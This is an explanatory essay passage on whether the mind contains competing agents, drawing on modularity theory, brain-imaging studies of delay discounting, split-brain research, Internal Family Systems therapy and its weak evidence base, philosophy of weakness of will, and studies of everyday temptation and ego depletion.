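In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), the psychologist Robert Kurzban argued that the mind consists of many modules, each of which evolved to handle a particular kind of problem. Because modules share only some of their information, a person can hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. Kurzban compared the part that explains a person's behaviour to a press secretary, who defends decisions without having made them. He argued that people can be hypocritical because the processes that condemn other people's conduct need not be the ones that choose one's own.

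If that is right, a man's sincere condemnation of violence may have little effect on what he does when someone insults him. Moral beliefs restrain a person only if they influence the process that selects the act, so evidence that people disapprove of killing doesn't show that their disapproval stops them.

Kurzban's view depends on evolution having produced many specialised mechanisms. La Cerra and Bingham (1998) had already disputed this in *The adaptive nature of the human neurocognitive architecture*, proposing that the demands of ancestral social life favoured a flexible brain rather than a vast array of adaptations to hunter-gatherer life. If they are right, a person might still have conflicting motives, but experience would have shaped more of them and heredity fewer. People with different upbringings could then differ a good deal in whether any of their motives opposed cruelty.

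### Sotala's shared workspace

Minsky's agents mostly lack a common language, so it is hard to see how an objection from one could reach the rest. Sotala's account, in a series of online essays he began in 2019, gives them a shared workspace. He takes the idea from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed. In this theory, many unconscious processes run at once and compete for a workspace that has very little room. Whatever wins becomes conscious, and the brain broadcasts it to all the other processes.

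Sotala treats these processes as subagents. One of them might put the thought of shouting at a colleague into the workspace, where another that predicts embarrassment can respond to it. Restraint could then work without a ruling self, because an idea that becomes conscious is exposed to every motive that might oppose it. It could fail when an act is so fast or habitual that it hardly passes through the workspace, or when an enraged person is so preoccupied with an insult that little else can enter it. Minsky similarly thought that pain and pleasure make rival goals seem small.

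In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of rival theories of consciousness, published a test in *Nature* of workspace theory and a rival theory. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures. Supporters of workspace theory had predicted a renewed burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, but the researchers mostly failed to find it. The rival theory also did poorly on some of its predictions. The experiment concerned how people become conscious of pictures, so it did not test Sotala's further idea that motives compete for the same workspace.

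### One valuation system or two?

Researchers can use brain scans to test more directly whether wanting a reward now and preferring to wait involve different parts of the brain. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned people while they chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Some regions associated with emotion and reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was immediate. Areas at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe responded to choices at all delays, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that two systems compete, one impatient and the other patient.

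But people also value immediate rewards more highly. A region that registered how much a person valued an option would respond strongly to immediate payments, even if it did not respond to immediacy itself. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher separated these explanations in 2007. They offered the same immediate $20 in every choice and varied only the amount and delay of the alternative, so a change in brain activity could not be due to the presence of an immediate reward. They also used each participant's choices to work out how steeply that person discounted the future.

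Activity in the supposedly impatient regions followed the value each person placed on the delayed payment. This activity fell quickly with delay in impatient people and slowly in patient ones. In a second study, published in 2010, Kable and Glimcher included choices in which even the earlier payment was 60 days away. The same regions still followed the value of the options. These results are good evidence against a system that responds mainly to immediate rewards, and they suggest that the brain values rewards at different delays on one scale.

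A single scale doesn't rule out conflict among the processes that feed into it or act on its results. Bernd Figner and colleagues reported in 2010 that when they disrupted the left prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses, people chose immediate rewards more often but rated the rewards' attractiveness much as before. So something other than valuation seems to help people wait. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) presents an economic model of a similar arrangement, in which a single coordinator divides limited resources among competing brain systems, each with private information about how much it needs.

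The clearest biological examples of competing motives come from simpler drives. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Nicholas Betley and his team showed in 2018 that acute pain suppresses the activity of hunger neurons in mice, but chronic pain does not. Hunger can also override chronic pain. Hungry mice spent less time than other mice licking an inflamed paw, but they reacted just as strongly to brief pain from heat or pressure. Researchers can therefore identify cells that belong to one motive and observe another motive suppressing their activity. Theories of restraint can't assume that a weaker motive keeps opposing a stronger one, because it may have no effect until the stronger one subsides.

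### What happens when surgeons divide the brain

Dramatic evidence for two agents in one head comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others showed pictures to one hemisphere at a time. In one test, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. His right hand picked a matching picture of a chicken, and his left hand picked a shovel. When the experimenters asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow.

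Patients' hands sometimes worked against each other as well. In *The Bisected Brain* (1970), Gazzaniga described a man who grabbed his wife with his left hand and shook her violently while his right hand tried to help her. This is a very literal case of one part of a person trying to restrain another from violence, but it is an anecdote about a man with a damaged brain. Such conflicts between the hands are uncommon and usually fade with time after surgery.

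In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the conclusion that the operation produces two minds. They tested two patients who could report, with either hand or in words, that a shape had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and roughly where. The standard account did not predict this. Yet the patients couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that two separate minds could look like one from outside, because each hemisphere has some control over both arms and can pick up cues from movements that the other has started.

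Tyler Santander and colleagues reported in 2025 that activity in the two hemispheres was far less coordinated in patients whose surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum. In a patient who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back, the coordination looked close to normal. If so few fibres can keep the hemispheres working together, split-brain cases are poor evidence that people with an intact callosum have two independent agents in their heads.

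### Which kinds of part the brain has

Decisions also don't seem to belong to a few well-defined regions. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups, published recordings from 279 brain areas in 139 mice that had learned to turn a small wheel in response to a picture. Activity related to the coming movement and to the reward appeared across almost the whole brain. This fits Minsky's idea that many small processes share the work, but it gives little support to the idea that agents such as Builder and Wrecker occupy separate places in the brain.

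The evidence best supports "several agents" in the sense of many specialised processes, some of which carry motives that can suppress one another. It also supports a looser division between the processes that value options and those that help a person act on a long-term choice. The case for two separate systems, one favouring immediate rewards and the other later ones, is weak. Brain research offers no direct evidence of lasting inner agents with their own memories and plans, outside the disputed split-brain cases.

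## What are subpersonalities, and how good is the evidence for them?

Some psychotherapists treat their patients as if they had lasting inner agents, although brain research gives little support to that idea. A subpersonality is a lasting part of a personality that has its own feelings, aims and manner and can direct behaviour for a time. It is much more like a person than Minsky's agents are, since a therapist can ask it what it fears and expect an answer.

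Roberto Assagioli, an Italian psychiatrist and early follower of Freud, made subpersonalities part of a therapy he called psychosynthesis. He noticed that people behave differently as parents, employees and friends, and thought these roles could develop their own wishes and habits. He believed that people are controlled by whatever they identify with, so he taught patients to say, for example, "I have some anger in me" instead of "I am angry." He thought a central self could then combine the subpersonalities into a more unified personality.

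The British psychologist John Rowan revived the idea in *Subpersonalities* (1990). He defined a subpersonality as a fairly lasting and independent region of the personality that can act as a person, and suggested that most people have about a dozen. That number is hard to interpret without a rule for telling two subpersonalities from one person in two moods. Rowan's subpersonalities come out in particular situations, which could make them poor at restraining one another. A man who is gentle at home and a bully at work may never feel that gentleness at work, where it is needed. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used a similar idea, doubling, to explain how Nazi doctors lived with what they did.

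### Exiles, managers and firefighters

Internal Family Systems (IFS), founded by the American family therapist Richard Schwartz, is now the best-known therapy of this kind. The journalist McAllen (2025) reports in *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet's New Favorite Therapy* that Schwartz tried in about 1981 to cure young people of bulimia by changing how their families got on. When this failed, he asked the patients why. They told him that whenever something bad happened, a "critic" attacked them, which made another part of them feel worthless and lonely until a binge rescued them from the feeling. Schwartz first suspected multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder, but then decided that he had parts too.

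He sorted parts into three roles:

- **Exiles** carry pain, shame or fear from past harm, and the other parts try to keep them out of awareness.
- **Managers** try to prevent anything from stirring up that pain, for example through perfectionism or by keeping other people at a distance.
- **Firefighters** react once the pain has broken through and smother it as fast as they can, often with drink, a binge or dissociation, a state in which people feel detached from themselves.

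Schwartz thinks every part means well, even if it does harm. In his view, a part's extreme beliefs and emotions, such as being convinced it is worthless, are "burdens" that it took on after some injury and can give up. He says everyone also has a Self, which is calm, curious and compassionate, and which no trauma can damage. Schwartz thinks that what feels like a sensible person in control is often just a group of managers, whereas Freud had put the ego in charge of dealing with the world.

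The Self is supposed to mediate between the parts without overpowering them. Ainslie asked how a farsighted planner could control shortsighted doers. Schwartz would reply that control is unnecessary because parts step back willingly once they trust the Self. He still has to explain why a frightened part would come to trust the Self in the middle of a crisis.

### How one conflict runs through the model

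One hypothetical example is a student with bulimia whose troubles resemble those of Schwartz's early patients. When she was eleven, her classmates mocked her body, and she has felt disgusting ever since. That feeling belongs to an exile. A manager keeps her on a strict diet and criticizes her body when she looks in the mirror, so that nobody else will have a reason to criticize it.

One evening her boyfriend cancels dinner. She tells herself that he has noticed her weight, and the old shame returns. This self-criticism was meant to protect her from that shame but has now triggered it. A firefighter takes over and she eats until she feels nothing. In response, the manager halves her food the next day, which leaves her hungrier, more ashamed and more likely to binge again.

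An IFS therapist would ask her to locate the critic in her body and say how she feels towards it. If she hates it, the therapist treats the hatred as another part and asks that part to step back. Once she is curious about the critic, she asks what it fears would happen if it stopped criticizing her. The answer might be that she would gain weight and everyone would laugh at her again.

The therapist approaches the exile only after the critic and the firefighter, the part that binges, have agreed. The student then pictures herself entering the classroom, comforting the eleven-year-old and taking her somewhere safe. She might also imagine the shame leaving as smoke. If this works, the critic has less shame to prevent and the firefighter has less to numb, so both can take on milder roles.

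### How opposed parts can make each other more extreme

Schwartz calls the struggle between the student's dieting and bingeing a polarisation, meaning that each part believes it must go to extremes because the other does. In *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025) similarly describe addiction as a polarisation between impulsivity and control, with both sides trying to manage feelings such as shame.

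This complicates the claim that inner conflict restrains people. The student's manager does stop her from bingeing on many evenings when she wants to, but it also adds to the hunger and shame that lead to the next binge. On Schwartz's theory, a stronger opposing motive may therefore mean fewer extreme acts today but worse ones next week.

Whether a polarisation gets worse should depend on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose the student eats 500 calories too few, then 400 too many, then 320 too few. Each swing is 80 per cent of the one before, so the swings soon die away. At 120 per cent, they would grow from 500 to 600, 720 and 864. Schwartz describes growing swings like these but doesn't say how to predict which conflicts will produce them.

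IFS therapists often regard a suicidal part as a firefighter, because death would end pain that nothing else has stopped. They warn that a therapist who pushes past a patient's protective parts to reach an exile may provoke the suicidal part. The same reasoning could apply to a man who attacks someone for humiliating him. It fits less well with a killer who plans calmly for months, since firefighters react to pain that has already broken through.

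Violent impulses also test Schwartz's belief that every part means well. He accepts that some people have "unattached burdens", which he does not count as parts. McAllen reports that these can include suicidal and homicidal impulses, and Schwartz has described telling a suicidal client to ask a light to take such a burden away. But if he can classify any malicious impulse as a burden, no impulse could count as evidence against his belief. Leah Benson, a psychotherapist whom McAllen interviewed, objects that this teaches people to disown violent thoughts they can't explain. Someone who believes that a wish to kill is not theirs may also take fewer precautions against acting on it.

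### Does the therapy help?

IFS spread much faster than the research on it. In *Internal Family Systems* (2024), the psychologists Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene found 45,764 therapists who mentioned IFS on the *Psychology Today* website, but only three studies that gave it some support. The table includes those three studies and two later ones.

| Problem treated | Participants | Comparison | Result |
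|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis, 2013 | 79 adults, 39 of them in IFS | Educational material | Less pain and depression with IFS, but no significant improvement in joint swelling or inflammation |
| Depression, 2016 | 37 female students | Cognitive behavioural or interpersonal therapy | Symptoms fell with every treatment, with no significant difference |
| PTSD after childhood trauma, 2021 | 17 adults | None | 92 per cent of those who finished no longer met the criteria for PTSD |
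| PTSD with addiction, 2025 | 10 adults | None | Seven finished, and PTSD symptoms and craving fell |
| PTSD, 2026 | 30 patients | None | 24 finished, and PTSD symptoms fell |

The arthritis trial assigned patients at random, which makes it stronger evidence than the three studies without a comparison group. But patients who had months of therapy also got far more attention than those who received leaflets, and attention alone can change how people rate their pain. McAllen notes no lasting improvement in anxiety.

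The trial with students compared IFS with established therapies, which is a harder test. But each group had only about 18 women, so the trial would probably have missed any difference much smaller than one standard deviation, and it can't show that the treatments work equally well. It also excluded anyone with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder, an eating disorder, a past suicide attempt or current thoughts of suicide, and these are the people for whom Schwartz's account of extreme acts matters most.

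People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, so many improve afterwards whatever the treatment. Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate that improvement from the therapy's effect. The IFS Institute, which Schwartz founded to train therapists, itself calls the 2021 study an uncontrolled feasibility pilot. In the 2025 study of PTSD and addiction, symptoms fell by 1.7 points a week on an 80-point scale, or about 20 points in twelve weeks. Craving fell by about 3 points on a 30-point scale.

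The improvement was smaller in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress*, by Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026). PTSD symptoms fell by 0.63 of a standard deviation, or roughly 9 points on the same scale. That is at the bottom of the 9-to-12-point range that researchers regard as a real improvement. Nobody reported an adverse event. Ally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the change to the programme.

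Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) reported a better test of that programme in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*. The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes a comparison with a nature-based stress reduction group, so that patients in both groups would receive attention, and lists a clinician's rating of PTSD as the main outcome. Joss and colleagues concluded that the programme was feasible and acceptable, meaning that patients will attend and tolerate it. This is a weaker claim than saying it reduces symptoms more than time in another group does.

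Many of the researchers also have a stake in the therapy. Schwartz co-authored the arthritis trial and the 2021 pilot. Decentrialz's *Program for Alleviating and Reducing Trauma, Stress, and Substance Use* lists the Foundation for Self Leadership, a charity that promotes IFS, as a collaborating sponsor of the 2025 study. The results may still be right, but a large trial by researchers with no connection to IFS would be more convincing.

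In a 2025 review for the journal *Clinical Psychologist*, Megan Buys called IFS promising for PTSD, depression and chronic pain, and asked for larger, more rigorous studies. The American Psychological Association told McAllen that IFS needed much more research before the experts behind its PTSD guideline could make a recommendation.

### Can the therapy do harm?

Brownstone and colleagues worry most about patients who have trouble telling what is real. They have seen signs in hospitals and private practice that therapists use IFS with people who have psychosis, even though IFS research has excluded them. They think encouraging these patients to split themselves into parts might leave them more disorganised. They add that former clients have sued IFS practitioners over false memories.

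In 2025 *New York* magazine published an investigation of Castlewood, a treatment centre whose former patients alleged that aggressive work with parts had given them false memories of abuse. Richard Schwartz had been a paid consultant there. The IFS Institute replied that the alleged methods broke its rules, which tell therapists not to validate recovered memories without corroborating evidence. *A clinical and methodological analysis of The Cut’s flawed coverage*, published in the newsletter nondualifs, accused the magazine of confusing Richard Schwartz with Mark Schwartz, Castlewood's former clinical co-director, whom patients had sued.

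The defenders may be right about who was responsible. But with so many therapists now offering IFS, patients also need to know how often it goes wrong in ordinary practice, and they can't learn that from studies of 10 or 30 people in a supervised clinic.

### Do the parts exist, or do therapists suggest them?

Even a large, successful trial of IFS would not show that people have exiles and firefighters, because IFS patients also talk to a sympathetic listener, practice being kinder to themselves and gradually revisit painful memories, any of which might help.

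Dissociative identity disorder is the clinical condition closest to what Schwartz describes, yet patients who have it can function better without becoming less divided. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* describes a trial that randomly assigned 59 patients with this or a similar disorder to individual therapy, with or without an additional group course. Both sets of patients reported functioning better, especially those who took the course, but their dissociative symptoms did not improve.

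Critics suspect that therapists create the parts themselves. When McAllen told Schwartz in an interview that she was sceptical of IFS, he asked her to find the scepticism in her body. She named her left abdomen. He then addressed it as "the skeptical part of Jessica" and told her to wait for its answer without thinking, but none came. He had assumed that a part was there to reply. A patient who has paid for help and trusts the therapist may try harder than a journalist to come up with an answer.

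Schwartz's account of the arthritis trial gives another reason for doubt. He says that patients asked the pain in their joints questions, and that parts using the pain answered that they would cripple the patients until the patients took care of themselves. But rheumatoid arthritis occurs when the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. The answers were wrong about the cause of the disease, even if the patients learned something about neglecting themselves. A vivid and sincere reply from a part is therefore poor evidence of how the part works.

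The journalist Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox in 2026, was also sceptical after trying IFS. DB Recovery Resources' *Internal Family Systems therapy* (2026) reports that she and the psychiatrist Carl Erik Fisher discuss how the therapy might help clients and also how it might harm them "epistemically", by leaving them with false beliefs about their own minds.

The best reply to the charge that therapists suggest parts to their patients is that Schwartz's patients talked about a critic and a worthless part before he had a theory to suggest. This is some evidence for subpersonalities, but people also say "part of me wants to leave" without meaning that an inner person does. His patients also had bulimia, with unusually sharp swings between control and bingeing, so they may not be typical. The evidence would be stronger if therapists who had never heard of IFS independently sorted other patients'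 parts into the same three roles.

Some supporters of the therapy make a more modest claim about parts. Ally and colleagues, in the 2026 study, describe them as self-organising patterns of emotion, thought and behaviour, conditioned by upbringing and culture. They compare these to self-schemas, or organised sets of beliefs about oneself. On this reading, the student's critic is a habit of attacking herself, triggered by anything shameful, and asking it what it fears helps her remember what the habit was for. Sotala's shared workspace would let such habits affect one another without any inner people. Schwartz rejects this kind of reading and insists in *No Bad Parts* that parts are neither imaginary nor metaphors.

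The learned-pattern reading involves fewer assumptions, and the trial results don't require more. It also allows for polarisation, since two habits can make each other worse just as two inner persons could. In the 2026 study, patients who criticised themselves more also tended to have more trouble regulating their emotions. This fits the idea that harsh self-control contributes to the outbursts it is meant to prevent, but severe distress could equally well cause both. To test this idea, researchers would have to reduce people's self-criticism while changing as little else as possible, then see whether they binged or drank less.

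## What does research on weakness of will show about which motive wins?

A student with bulimia may keep bingeing even while she believes she ought to stop. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, and define it as acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. Eating cake while sleepwalking doesn't count, because a sleepwalker isn't acting intentionally. Eating cake despite thinking it unhealthy doesn't necessarily count either, since someone can believe that a cake is bad for her and still judge that eating it today is best overall.

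Weakness of will matters for restraint because most people judge that killing is wrong. That judgment alone would stop them if they always did what they judged best. Otherwise, what they do also depends on their other motives.

### Can people knowingly do what they think is worse?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes Socrates' claim in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody carries on with one course of action while believing that a better one is open to him. Socrates argues that pleasures look bigger when they are close, as objects do, so a person who seems to give in to pleasure has misjudged its size. Ainslie also thinks that nearness makes a reward more attractive, but in his theory the tempted person needn't be mistaken about anything.

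Aristotle objected in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with how people behave, but his own explanation conceded part of it. He said the akratic person has knowledge only in the way a drunk does when he recites verses without taking in their meaning. He also distinguished two kinds of akrasia. Impetuous people act before they deliberate, while weak people deliberate and then fail to stick to their conclusion. Anger usually works in the first way, like a hasty servant who runs off before hearing all his instructions. If that is right, a man who judges that he shouldn't hit his brother may still hit him because he acts before thinking about it.

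In the twentieth century, the British philosopher R. M. Hare defended a position close to Socrates', holding that sincerely thinking "I ought to do this" includes telling oneself to do it. Anyone who can do it but doesn't must therefore not have sincerely thought so. On this view, a person who seems akratic either was unable to do what she thought she ought to do, as Hare thought Medea was, or meant by "ought" only that other people would disapprove if she didn't do it. J. L. Austin had already described a case that fits neither explanation. A man at a college dinner takes two segments of an ice-cream dessert although there is only one for each guest. He may be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch or gobble, and Austin remarked that people often succumb to temptation calmly.

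### Davidson's three claims

The American philosopher Donald Davidson set out the problem most exactly in 1970. He found three claims plausible, although they seem unable to be true together:

1. If a person wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, she will do the first if she intentionally does either of them.
2. If she judges that the first would be better, she wants to do it more.
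3. People sometimes act intentionally against their judgment of what would be best.

The first two claims connect judgment to wanting and wanting to action, which seems to rule out the third. Davidson answered this by distinguishing two judgments. Hercule Poirot might notice that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty, since he may want to look for more evidence first. Similarly, a drinker can judge that, given all her reasons, it would be better to stop, without concluding that it would be better to stop. Only that conclusion would make her want to stop more than she wants to drink. She doesn't contradict herself by carrying on, but Davidson thought her irrational because she breaks the principle that people should do what is best given all their available reasons.

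Most later philosophers have found this too restrictive. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend assumes he must think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to be acting against his final judgment, which Davidson says is impossible.

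The simplest way to allow for Sam is to give up the second claim. Alfred Mele argues that the strength of a desire can fail to match how highly a person rates what she desires, for example when the reward is close. This fits the experiments on delayed rewards. But the wider the gap between a person's judgment and her desire, the more she looks like someone acting under a compulsion, and the less clear it is that she acts freely.

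Multi-agent models make akrasia, or weakness of will, less mysterious. Sotala's essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* treats it as a disagreement among subagents. A man who keeps checking his phone thinks he knows better, but on this account only some of his subsystems have concluded that he should stop. The others haven't, and they have enough influence to keep the habit going. This fits Socrates' view that no one knowingly chooses the worse option, because the mind as a whole never chooses what it takes to be worse.

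### Giving up a resolution

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that most people understand weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily, and that philosophers had mistakenly focused on akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgment. A resolution is an intention formed to withstand inclinations a person expects to have later. For example, someone who expects to feel lazy on Tuesday might resolve on Monday to run five miles the next day. If she then stays at home because she feels lazy, she is weak-willed, but she isn't if she stays at home because she broke her leg that morning. She may also be weak-willed without being akratic, if she persuades herself on Tuesday that running isn't such a good idea.

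Holton and May later ran experiments on how people ordinarily use the phrase "weakness of will". They concluded in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that neither Holton's earlier account nor Mele's was quite right. People seem to apply the phrase more loosely, depending on how many typical features a case has.

The distinction is useful here because someone can resolve to do a terrible thing. A man might swear to kill his brother-in-law on Friday, then feel sick when he sees him and go home. He has given in to the kind of feeling he meant his resolution to withstand, so by Holton's standard he may well be weak-willed, even though his weakness saved a life. Alison McIntyre accepts that people who abandon a resolution have failed at managing themselves, but thinks that sticking to a foolish one can be much worse. Holton's example of a foolish resolution is going two days without water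 just to see what it feels like.

Yao (2017) argues in *Strong-willed Akrasia* that people can be strong-willed when they act against their best judgment. If so, the self-control that Ainslie thought revenge requires could help people take revenge even when they believe it is wrong.

### When sympathy opposes principle

Most of these philosophers' examples involve a sensible judgment and an unwise desire. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, considered people whose principles were worse than their feelings. He used "sympathy" to mean every kind of fellow feeling, including reluctance to bring misfortune on someone else. He didn't think sympathy was always right. For example, a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may have to ignore her pity and hand the child over.

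Huck, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's novel, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck begins to feel guilty about helping Jim escape, because he regards Jim as the property of Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. Then Jim says he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or have the children stolen if their owner won't sell. Huck is horrified and sets off in a canoe to report him. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck loses his determination, though he still thinks he has to report Jim. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white.

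Bennett points out that Huck has arguments for turning Jim in and none for protecting him. Huck never considers that slavery might be wrong, or that he owes Jim something as a friend. He just feels sick, and afterwards he decides that he is too weak to do right and had better stop trying. His akrasia, or acting against his own judgment, has kept Jim out of slavery.

Bennett's second case is Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and directed the murder of Europe's Jews. In a speech to SS generals, Himmler praised his men for enduring the sight of a hundred, five hundred or a thousand corpses lying together while remaining "decent fellows". As Bennett reads him, Himmler thought that killing one's sympathies was the easy way out, and that keeping them and acting against them was more glorious. He wanted his men to avoid becoming either heartless brutes or nervous wrecks. When his physician, Felix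 Kersten, protested at the plan to destroy the Jews, Himmler reportedly replied that it would be a great burden for him to bear. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a lifelong division in his mind.

If Bennett is right, Himmler's sympathy conflicted with his principles and made him ill, but it saved nobody. Under those principles, the more the killing distressed a man, the more credit he could claim for carrying on. But the evidence that Himmler felt much sympathy is weaker than Bennett suggests. The speech was meant to reassure men who had taken part in mass murder, and Himmler had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a tragic figure. Kersten is not a reliable witness either. The Dutch historian Loe de Jong concluded that Kersten had made up the plan to deport the Dutch people that he claimed to have prevented.

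Bennett's third case is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who preached that sinners deserved to burn for ever and that the saints in heaven would rejoice to see it. Bennett judged this morality worse than Himmler's, and found little sign that Edwards felt any sympathy that conflicted with it. Edwards did not torment the damned himself, but pity need not be the reason, because his theology left their punishment to God.

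After saving Jim, Huck decides to do whatever comes handiest at the time. Bennett thinks this works for Huck only because he is kind, and that even kind people need principles for the times when they are angry, depressed or selfish. He also thinks people should let their sympathies influence their principles, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. Sympathy may therefore restrain one person and principle another, or each may restrain the same person at different times.

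### How reliable is Huck's sympathy?

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck acts for a good reason without knowing it, rather than on a mere feeling. On her account, he keeps noticing things during the journey that show that Jim is a person like himself, but he never puts this into words, and his conscious judgment doesn't yet reflect it. Arpaly holds more generally that a person's best judgment is just one more belief, and may be less reasonable than the impulse it opposes. Defenders of the traditional view reply that someone who ignores her own conclusion has still reasoned badly, even if by luck the result is good.

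In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) objects to both readings because of the novel's ending. Jim is locked in a cabin, and Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Tom wants an escape like those in adventure stories, so they keep Jim there for three weeks and fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck says nothing could have worked better. Huck objects to some of Tom's plans on practical grounds but shows no concern about hurting Jim.

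Clarke also notices that Huck's sympathy was selective from the start. When Jim talked of freeing his wife and children, Huck felt no sympathy for them but did feel it for the man who owned them. Clarke concludes that Huck's sympathies are often shaped by the same principles they are supposed to check. If so, a bad morality can both outweigh sympathy and determine who receives it.

Clarke also explains the timing of Huck's guilt by what he happens to have in mind. When Jim first says that he has run away, Huck promises to keep the secret and feels no guilt about it for several chapters. Jim has just said that Miss Watson meant to sell him down the river, away from his family, and Huck disapproves of separating families. By the time Jim is looking forward to his freedom, Huck is no longer thinking about that sale, and his conscience starts to trouble him. Later, Jim's shout about friendship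 comes just as Huck is paddling off to betray him. The story illustrates how the same two motives can produce opposite results within days, though it can't show how often sympathy prevents harm, because Huck is fictional.

### How often do people resist everyday desires?

Psychologists have tried to measure how such conflicts usually end. *Everyday temptations* describes a study in which adults in and around the German city of Würzburg carried devices that signalled seven times a day. At each signal, they reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it and how much it conflicted with their other goals. They answered 92 per cent of the signals and reported a current desire at half of them. The most common desires were for food, sleep and drink.

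In-Mind's *Yielding to temptation*, a summary of research for general readers, says that about a third of people's desires conflict with other goals. The exact share depends on where one draws the line, because participants rated conflict on a scale from 0 to 4. *Self-control in daily life*, a later study of the strategies people use, gives 42 per cent as the proportion of the time that people try to resist. In the Würzburg study, people who tried to resist a desire still acted on it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent when they didn't try. For 100 typical desires, those rates give the following results:

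| | Acted on | Not acted on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to resist | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Did not try | 41 | 17 | 58 |

If people had acted on the 42 resisted desires as often as on the others, they would have done so about 29 times instead of 7, so resistance may have prevented about 22 acts per 100 desires. That estimate assumes that the two sets of desires were otherwise alike, and it relies on people's memory of what they had tried to do. Someone who has just eaten cake may prefer to say that she never tried to resist, which would make resistance look more effective than it was. Another 17 desires in the table were neither resisted nor acted on, perhaps because the person had no opportunity or lost interest.

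People didn't necessarily act on their strongest desires. According to *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, which analyses the same reports, people felt desires for sleep and sex most intensely, and desires for tobacco and alcohol least. Yet the desires they found hardest to resist were for media and work, according to the University of Chicago's *Study finds lure of entertainment, work hard for people to resist*. A phone is usually within reach and using it for a few minutes has little consequence, so people may act on a mild desire for it when they would not act on a stronger one for sex.

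### Good self-control often means less conflict

*Everyday temptations* tested two predictions about people with high trait self-control, meaning people whose questionnaire answers suggest they are generally disciplined. The results favoured the prediction that these people have habits that keep them away from temptation, so they have less to resist, over the prediction that they resist more often and more successfully. This agrees with the evidence that Wenzel et al. review.

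Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht found something similar in 2017, when they followed 159 students through a term. Students who met more temptations made less progress towards their goals, but the effort they put into resisting made no clear difference. One possible reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Matthew Haug, is that disciplined people direct their attention in ways that keep conflicting desires from growing strong enough to need resisting. Haug places people with high self-control somewhere between Aristotle's continent person, who has bad desires and masters them, and his temperate person, who doesn't have them. Wenzel et al. add that people with high self-control tend to be happier in daily life, which suggests that they aren't constantly denying themselves things.

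Resistance is still useful when a temptation arises. *Self-control in daily life* found that different strategies worked about equally well, and that people did especially well when they combined several.

### Does self-control run out?

For years, many psychologists thought that resisting one temptation left people less able to resist the next. They called this ego depletion and explained it by saying that self-control is a limited supply that gets used up. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control, another does an easier version, and both then do a second demanding task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task. An early meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many such experiments, found a medium-sized effect, but later analyses suggested that publication bias had inflated it.

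Two large projects then tested the effect with methods registered in advance. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* combined data from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants, and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, used 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants and found a difference of 0.06, which was also not significant. A difference of 0.06 means that a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The second project's results were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of around 0.30, the size its researchers had proposed as realistic.

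When Vohs and colleagues included participants whom their rules had excluded, the difference rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. It also seemed larger among people who said they were tired. These results were exploratory and are better treated as suggestions for further research. The two projects also don't rule out that exhaustion can weaken self-control, because their tasks were short and probably few participants were as tired as a parent who hasn't slept for three nights.

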